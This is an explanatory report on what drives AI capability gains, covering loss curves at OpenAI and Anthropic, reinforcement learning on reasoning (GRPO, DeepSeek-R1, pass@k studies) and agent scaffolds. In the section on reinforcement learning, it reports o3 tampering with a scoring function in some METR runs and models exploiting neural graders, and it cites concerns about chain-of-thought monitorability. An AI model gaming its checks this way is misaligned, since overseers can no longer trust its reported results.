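Anthropic's curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The company measures loss on its own code and in its own units, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

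A similar change at a second company makes it less likely that the one at OpenAI was purely a measurement error. Ord's objection about code still applies, since both companies test on code and may have trained on more of it. The November model is better evidence that pretraining still matters. Its loss was much lower, and it scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The three Sonnet models, by contrast, scored higher without a change in loss.

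Kaplan also has reservations about using loss to limit development, because companies can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test, and because a limit would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how poorly loss can measure ability. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable.

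If loss tracks intelligence even roughly, a sevenfold acceleration should show up in the capability indices. METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own index. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered on December 5. Models differ both in how well they predict and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that checks its work over 50,000 tokens can beat a better predictor that gains nothing after the first 1,000. The indices let models use as many tokens as improve their results, so improvement of either kind raises the score.

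By this explanation, OpenAI's models improved through 2025 mainly by making better use of more tokens, and better base models contributed more in 2026. The ECI could then rise at a steady pace even as the source of the progress changed. This is a hypothesis in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, but some other evidence is consistent with it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results in which base models with lower loss lead to finished models that can do more without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's ability to work without written reasoning improved suddenly during the steep fall in loss.

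The indices may also have missed a real jump. METR reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Researchers could test this directly by giving older and newer models the same low limit on output tokens and checking whether the break appears in their scores.

### How much improves at a fixed loss

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 covers a few models from one company. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in open-weight models. Because anyone can download these models' parameters, he could measure each base model's loss himself, using the same text for all of them.

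He took every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For the test text he assembled three collections (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each from three datasets, all written after the models' training data ended. He also adjusted the losses so that differences between tokenizers would not affect them. He then fitted this formula:

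ECI = constant + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The coefficient b measures how much a better base model raises scores, and c measures how much scores rise each year among models with equally good bases. The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two models had the same base loss but were released 18 months apart, the later one would therefore score about 10 points higher.

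For comparison, he used Epoch AI's method for tracking the frontier to measure how quickly the best open-weight reasoning models had improved. They gained 13.3 points a year, with a 90 percent interval from 11.6 to 14.9. Models with equally good bases gained 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the frontier's rate, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent.

The choice between web text, code and miscellaneous data hardly changed the estimate. This is some reassurance about OpenAI's use of code, although it doesn't rule out a problem specific to OpenAI's models. Restricting the data to a single laboratory changed the estimate more, but the result stayed within the error bars.

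The coefficient c includes everything that raised scores without improving the base model, so the 52 percent is not the share of progress due to new components. Some of the gain came from new training methods, and some came from more compute for reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought, which is scale applied to stages that already existed. Developers may also have trained on the outputs of stronger models or targeted the benchmarks more closely, and the formula doesn't separate these effects.

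The remaining 48 percent can't all be credited to scale. Network design and data quality, as well as size, affect how well a base model predicts, and Ivanov's loss figures don't separate these causes. He also didn't measure the remainder directly. The 13.3 points describe only the best models at each date, while the 6.9 points come from all 19, so the smaller figure may not be a true share of the larger.

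The sample begins after developers introduced reasoning training and contains only reasoning models, so it includes no step comparable to the one from GPT-4o to o1. OpenAI gained 22 points at nearly constant loss in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, or about 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's figure. This pair is unusually favorable, but one would expect a large difference if adding a component brings a burst of progress and refining it brings less.

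Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading companies' closed models. His formula also assumes that gains from better base models and gains from better post-training add together without affecting each other. Larsen and colleagues consider it unclear how far post-training can advance without better base models, but think it plausible that current base models are already good enough for it to advance a long way. If stronger base models make reinforcement learning more productive, some of the 6.9 points a year depended on pretraining improving at the same time, and the rate would fall if developers stopped improving their base models.

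## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was central to OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3, while pretraining loss barely changed. This makes it the strongest recent example of an added component improving capability. OpenAI has published few details of its method, but DeepSeek published a full description of its own in January 2025, and other researchers have since tested similar methods on models small enough to study closely.

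### One update on four answers

The training needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming problems with tests. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, each ending in an answer. The program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

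DeepSeek's algorithm is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. "Policy" is the field's word for the model that makes the attempts, and "group-relative" means that the algorithm judges each attempt against the others at the same question. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a model tries four times to multiply 17 by 24 and gets it right only once, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

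| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 | 25% | 37% |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 25% | 21% |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 | 25% | 21% |
| 384 | 0 | −0.58 | 25% | 21% |

The probabilities come from a toy model that can give only these four answers. The update adds a quarter of each answer's advantage to its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In a real model, one update changes any one answer's probability far less, but it also changes how the model handles other questions. GRPO limits each update by giving no credit for changing an answer's probability beyond a set ratio, and by subtracting a penalty if the model drifts too far from a reference copy.

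If three answers are right and one is wrong, the right ones get +0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

The checker has to be hard to exploit. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning because models learn to exploit them during long training runs. Models can also exploit grading programs. In a test described in OpenAI's system card for o3, METR asked the model to speed up a piece of code, and the model successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs.

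### Training without worked examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek post-trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no worked solutions. The only instruction was to write its reasoning before its answer. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400 steps came to about 5.3 million attempts.

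Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining.

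R1-Zero's chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Its accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so the old limit had probably been restricting both.

"Without human examples" describes only the post-training. DeepSeek says the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore been trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning began.

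R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning, and published scores for each stage. The benchmarks included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; Codeforces, a programming contest; and IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

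| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
| R1 after a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| R1 after more examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 78.1% |
| R1 after a second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

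The first round of reinforcement learning raised R1's score on AIME, a math test, by 15 points but barely changed its score on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. Training on the initial examples had already made R1 much better than R1-Zero at following instructions. R1 needed both the examples and the reinforcement learning to be a useful product.

### Does the training create abilities?

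R1-Zero's base model already solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems, so it may have had most of the ability but used it unreliably. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, pass@1 is 1 percent, but pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or 92 percent.

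Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Consider a test with only two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems when given only a few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one run, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics and tested it on held-out problems.

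| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, another trained version of the model solved 19 and its base model solved 23, including those 19. Among about 50 programming problems, a different trained model solved only one that its starting model had missed.

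AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts can get some right by luck. To check for this, the team read the chains of thought that led to the rarest correct answers. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 hard problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME, so luck doesn't explain most of the result.

The finding that reinforcement learning shrinks the range of problems a model can solve is less secure. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and three of them matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the same held-out mathematics problems. The safer conclusion is that these short runs did not expand the range. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's chains of thought solved more problems than its base model at every k, so it could learn more than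 reinforcement learning had taught it.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers took 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. Most of the improvement came from learning the expected answer format, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

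Even if training only makes existing abilities reliable, that can be as useful as a new ability. A user without an answer key can't pick the one correct attempt out of 256. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake only 0.5 percent of the time, but at 99 percent per step it does so about 60 percent of the time.

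### Problems the base model never solves

There is a mathematical argument that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that algorithms like GRPO can't make progress if a model never produces a correct answer, because all the rewards are zero, as with the four wrong answers above.

The argument is sound but rules out less than it seems to, because the model changes during training. A question that gives no signal at the start may give one later, after the model has learned from easier questions or from partial credit.

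*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used partial credit on programming tasks that its starting model had never solved. Training with GRPO failed when only fully correct programs earned a reward. The researchers then rewarded the share of tests each program passed, until the model solved whole tasks, though less than 1 percent of the time. When they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, the model eventually solved nearly all the tasks.

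In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters with simple rules, such as turning "ae" into "c". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. If it applied one rule at a time, it could finish only the shortest problems within that limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on the three easier levels, the model could solve problems from the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

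The model did this by merging rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a". These merged steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and the model then reused them on new problems. Training on successful attempts alone worked less well, because the model also copied any invalid shortcuts in those attempts. GRPO discouraged such shortcuts because they were more common in failed attempts.

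The team found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. But in the letter experiment, the base model had already learned every rule and mostly lacked room to apply them one at a time. Reinforcement learning therefore built a more efficient procedure from existing parts, which goes beyond improving reliability but falls short of learning from scratch.

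Results from longer training offer another reply to Yue and colleagues. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies that its base model could not find. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that scores often level off or suddenly fall when a run is extended, but that resetting the optimizer and the reference copy of the model allowed further improvement. A plateau can thus come from the training setup, even if the base model is capable of more.

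Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess, where they could measure the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves. A model that picks a move 4 percent of the time will almost certainly pick it at least once in 256 attempts, so what Shen's team counts as a discovery could count as an existing ability in a pass@256 test.

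### Combining skills

Several teams have tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and often reached more than 69 percent accuracy on each, but in almost all cases the models failed problems that required two of the skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on separate skills did not reliably carry over to combined tasks.

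Training on combinations works much better. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the answer to the first was an input to the second, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent, compared with 40 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78 percent, compared with 58 percent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models handled longer lists of numbers than those in their training problems, as well as solutions with new structures.

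Researchers disagree about what a model must learn before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could combine two skills if the model had mastered each one first. In *Select and Improve* (2026), mastery of the separate skills was not enough. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the model had already seen examples of two-part chains. Whether the model could occasionally solve a combined task by chance may explain the difference, because a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from.

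### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a component that developers can also scale. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance depends on the compute spent on it. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A model with a starting score of 20 percent, a ceiling of 60 percent, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1 would reach 40 percent after 2,000 hours and 56 percent after 20,000. Another tenfold increase in compute, to 200,000 hours, would add only about 3 points, bringing the score to just under 60 percent.

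The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. However, the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve forecast progress only on familiar kinds of question.

The ceiling depends partly on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised one recipe's estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, but made little difference in the team's final recipe. With larger batches of questions, the model learned more slowly but had a higher ceiling. As with network designs, a method that looks best in a small experiment can fall behind in a large one. Many other choices, such as how to normalize the advantages, mostly changed how fast the model learned.

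Nobody has observed these ceilings directly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to reinforcement-learning runs, one that levels off and one that adds the same number of accuracy points for every tenfold increase in compute. Both matched the data well over the observed range. The second curve must eventually stop fitting because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, but the data don't show where.

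The base model also matters a great deal. Khatri and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models gained more from the same compute and data, though the advantage began to level off at the largest sizes.

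Shen and colleagues measured more systematically how the results of reinforcement learning depend on pretraining. They pretrained chess models of different sizes on different amounts of human play, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted the models' final ranking almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99 in absolute value at the highest reinforcement-learning budget. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The team found the same two patterns in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

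This makes it more likely that some of the gains Ivanov measured at a fixed pretraining loss depended on base models improving at the same time.

Shen's team also worked out how best to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. With a small budget, it was better to improve the base model first. Reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16 in the larger models, and extra pretraining often raised it more. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings and suggests that pretraining does more than reinforcement learning to widen the range of problems a model can solve.

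### Longer reasoning at the time of use

Developers can also spend more compute on each answer. One way is to sample many answers and take the most common, as DeepSeek did to raise R1-Zero's score by 9 points. This method has its own limit, because it works reliably only when the right answer is the one the model gives most often. If the right answer appears 40 percent of the time and the wrong ones are scattered, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if the right answer appears 20 percent of the time and one wrong answer appears 30 percent of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

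The other way is to let each chain of thought run longer. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit during training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model with the higher limit improved more slowly at first, but it had a higher estimated ceiling and eventually overtook the other. But more tokens do not always mean deeper reasoning. In the chess experiments, training made the models consider more alternative moves but not look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

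The time horizon of models that reason in writing before answering has doubled about every six months on software tasks, roughly twice as fast as Ward and colleagues found for models that answer immediately. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Ward's team attributes most of the gains since then to written reasoning. The comparison is inexact because the two trends come from different sets of tasks.

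The benefit also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that the compute-equivalent gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning was four times as large on practice AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI considers these estimates highly uncertain and expects the gain on some tasks to be close to 1x, where 1x means no benefit.

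### The acceleration since 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up by about 40 percent in October 2024.

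In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight possible trends by fitting each to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best description was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data don't prove a sudden break.

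The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. The estimated break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. In Epoch AI's data, the first gains after that date came from non-reasoning models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 132.3 in May, about 5 points above GPT-4 Turbo. The slower trend before the break also depends on old models with very uncertain scores, such as GPT-3.5, whose 90 percent interval runs from 104 to 122.

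The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. The difference in timing is evidence against causes that would have affected both companies at once, such as a change in the benchmarks. It could be explained by each company adopting a new method at a different time, but also by changes to base models, data or budgets, which each company makes on its own schedule.

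OpenAI's scores from Epoch AI rose only 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then rose much faster from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic's scores rose more evenly through 2025. They gained 11 points in the 11 months from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12 in the next eight months, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 8 in the nine months after that, to Claude Opus 4.5.

The agreement between the measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. The three that show a speedup consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much.

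The acceleration may also be temporary. In a forum comment, Popst argues that companies have been rapidly expanding expensive methods that started from a very low level. He thinks AI help with research is an unlikely cause, because the index began rising faster at least 18 months before models were good enough at coding to speed up researchers. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. If a company's reinforcement learning starts at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute, as R1-Zero's did, two tenfold increases bring it to nearly four times pretraining compute. After that, reinforcement-learning compute can grow only about as fast as the company's whole compute budget.

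## Tools, memory and teams of agents around a fixed model

Unlike reinforcement learning, adding tools, memory stores or extra copies of a model leaves its parameters unchanged. These additions are easier to study than most components because a researcher can run the same model in two scaffolds and compare the scores.

### How the loop works

A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to carry out its actions. The scaffold first gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search for files that mention "pandas". The scaffold runs the search and appends the result, perhaps "Found 5 files", to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request, until it gives an answer or runs out of steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of this loop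 in roughly this form:

action = π(history)

observation = E(action)

new history = history + action + observation

Here π is the model and E is the environment, such as a file system or the web. All information gathered during the task goes into the history. On long tasks, the history outgrows the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once.

External memory is one way to keep an agent's history from getting too long. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a typical version, a scaffold that saves long tool outputs to files and leaves only a file path and a short preview in the history. If the history still gets too long, the scaffold shortens old messages and finally has a model summarize them. The model can reopen a saved file, but it can easily lose a detail that the summary left out.

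Retrieval software searches a database for passages similar to the current text and gives them to the model. A model can also delegate by starting another copy of itself with a smaller task and an empty history. That copy might read a hundred pages and return one paragraph. This saves space in the first copy's context window, but the paragraph may omit something important.

### Changing only the scaffold

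Most of the controlled tests use coding tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to fix, Hu and colleagues found that the best and worst scaffolds for a single model were up to 19.4 percentage points apart. The gap between Claude models in a single scaffold was 22.8 points. These are leaderboard results, so some teams may have put more effort into tuning than others.

*ReCreate* (2026) compared five open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 similar bugs. The best scaffold solved 147. At least one of the five solved 184, and all five solved only 52. *ReCreate* treats the 37 bugs that the best scaffold missed but another solved as failures that a better scaffold could fix. But using five scaffolds also means making five attempts at each bug, and running the best scaffold five times would probably have solved more than 147.

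Hu and colleagues tested which parts of a scaffold help by adding components to mini-SWE-agent, which lets a model do little more than run commands. They used 200 tasks that required writing a whole software project, with a limit of 300 steps. Adding all the components raised the score by 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most of the benefit of a full commercial-style scaffold. Tools for reading and editing files helped consistently, as did subagents (delegated copies) with task-specific instructions. General-purpose subagents and automatic compression of the history sometimes lowered the score.

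*Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that improved its own scaffold automatically and reached 71.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Long-term memory added 5.6 points, tools added 3.3, and middleware (the software between the model and its tools) added 2.2. The system's rewritten instructions to the model lowered the score by 2.3 points when tested alone. The improved scaffold also worked with other model families, which suggests it wasn't just tuned to one model.

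### A model that calls itself

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a scaffold for very long inputs. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python program instead of putting it in the model's context window. The model writes code to examine the input, and that code can call further copies of the model on parts of it.

A simplified version of one of their tasks shows why this helps. The input is 1,000 short questions, and the model has to list every pair in which both ask about a place.

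1. The scaffold tells the model how long the input is, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The model prints a few lines to check the format.
3. It writes a loop that cuts the list into 20 batches of 50 questions and sends each batch to another copy, which labels the questions by topic.
4. The program stores the labels in a second variable, so they don't fill up the first copy's context window.
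5. If 100 questions are about places, a few more lines of code produce all 4,950 pairs, and the scaffold returns them as the answer.

The scaffold needs a language model to label the questions, but it can pair them with just a loop. Without the scaffold, the model would have to keep track of all the labels and write out thousands of pairs one token at a time.

The real test, OOLONG-Pairs, has 20 tasks. The inputs are about 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's context window of 272,000. The score below (F1) combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the model listed. The GPT-5 runs used the weaker GPT-5-mini for recursive calls to save money.

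| Method | GPT-5 | Average cost | Qwen3-Coder | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | $0.16 | 0.1 | $0.05 |
| CodeAct, an older scaffold, with calls to copies | 28.4 | $1.11 | 0.1 | $1.49 |
| Input stored as a variable, no calls | 43.9 | $0.69 | 17.3 | $1.77 |
| One level of calls | 58.0 | $0.33 | 23.1 | $1.02 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | $0.33 | 19.0 | $1.61 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | $0.39 | 21.1 | $1.67 |

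With GPT-5, more than half of the improvement came from letting the model run code on the stored input, before any recursion. The smaller differences between levels are uncertain because there were only 20 tasks.

Recursion is also unnecessary for some much longer inputs. On a research test with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the documents didn't fit in its context window. The recursive version scored 91.3 percent at an average cost of $0.99. But OpenCode, a general coding scaffold, scored 94.0 percent when the researchers put the documents in files. That test requires finding a few relevant documents, so a good search is enough. OpenCode scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, which requires using nearly every line of the input.

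The scaffold had mixed results on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems. It raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 percent and its chess score from 36.6 to 93.0, but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6. When the researchers added hints on how to split up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 and the overall score to 65.6. The model could evidently solve many of the parts but often failed to divide the problems well. People supplied some of that skill through the hints, so the scores with hints don't measure the scaffold alone.

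### Why the gains don't simply add

How much the CodeAct scaffold improves a model's score depends on the model. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder both scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs without a scaffold. CodeAct raised GPT-5's score by 28.3 points but left Qwen3-Coder's unchanged, although it made each Qwen3-Coder run cost about 30 times as much.

Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder made far more syntax errors than GPT-5, and that deeper recursion spread the errors to more calls. Suppose a scaffold works only if the model both writes a correct program and reads each part of the input correctly. If these are independent, their probabilities multiply. A model that does each 90 percent of the time succeeds 81 percent of the time, while one that does each 30 percent of the time succeeds 9 percent, though both might fail completely without the scaffold.

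Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On large, open-ended software tasks, only the stronger models reliably benefited from the more complex scaffold.

In other cases the weaker model gains more. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested two versions of a coding model on writing individual functions, with and without a scaffold limited to ten steps. With the scaffold, the 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 5.9 to 24.5, while the 32-billion-parameter version's score fell from 66.6 to 39.6. The larger version reached 63.5 when allowed 75 steps, so the short limit caused most of its loss, but the scaffold still did not help it.

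In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds to help a weaker model on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it reached with a scaffold based on human designs. The strong model had worked out the structure of the task once and written much of it into code, so the weaker model had less to solve. Stronger target models had less room to improve, and a scaffold could turn their correct answers into wrong ones.

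A scaffold that supplies a missing skill therefore tends to help weak models most, while one that takes skill to use helps strong models most. The contributions of the model and the scaffold multiply only in the second case.

### The compute-equivalent gains of 2023

Davidson and colleagues made the early attempt to convert such additions into compute-equivalent gains. Apart from the tools and verification methods described earlier, they reported these estimates:

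| Addition | Test | Gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a text database | Predicting Wikipedia articles | 43x | Under 1.1x |
| The same | Predicting general web text | 8x to 17x | Under 1.1x |
| Training to use a web browser | Long answers to questions | About 13x | 1x |
| Agent that searches over many attempts | Short programming problems | Over 10x | About 80x |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | Mathematical word problems | About 9x | Up to 10x |

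The figures describe the models of that time, and the last one, 9x for chain-of-thought prompts, already looked doubtful in 2023. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models. The original comparison had also used a large model trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Current reasoning models write chains of thought without a special prompt, so the 9x doesn't apply to them.

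The agent figure is based on a result in which GPT-3.5 in a search scaffold beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt, and on a guess that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. The researchers gave no figure for most agent tasks, where the gain is undefined because a model without tools can't create files or browse the web.

Their conclusion that gains are large but narrow has held up better than the individual numbers. The same retrieval system that gave a 43x gain on Wikipedia gave almost none on two other datasets, and Toolformer was no better at translation even with a translation tool. They also expected several additions together to give a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains, because the additions would partly fix the same failures.

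### Whether later models make scaffolds unnecessary

Many researchers expect scaffolds to be temporary because later models will learn to do the same things. The business professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, admits that he was wrong to think people would have to design how groups of agents work together. Developers had already built elaborate systems to give models the right information and lead them through tasks step by step, but newer models learned to find information and plan the steps themselves. He sees this as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson.

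Bug-fixing tests mostly support him. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, scored 76.8 percent, and the much more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6. Hu and colleagues also found that OpenHands' lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with a stronger model. The lead may have shrunk partly because higher scores leave fewer unsolved bugs for a better scaffold to fix.

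*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three recent open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 harder coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7 percent, and the task itself 32 percent. If about half the runs succeed, a scaffold's success rate typically differs from the average by about 3 percentage points, and a model's by about 8. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent but 1.3 million in Pi, a scaffold with better file tools. GLM-5.3, however, used about 3.6 million in all three.

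The gap has persisted on other kinds of work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts per question. He compared a simple loop with two scaffolds that separate planning from action. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model he tested, but only 6 points apart for GPT-5.5.

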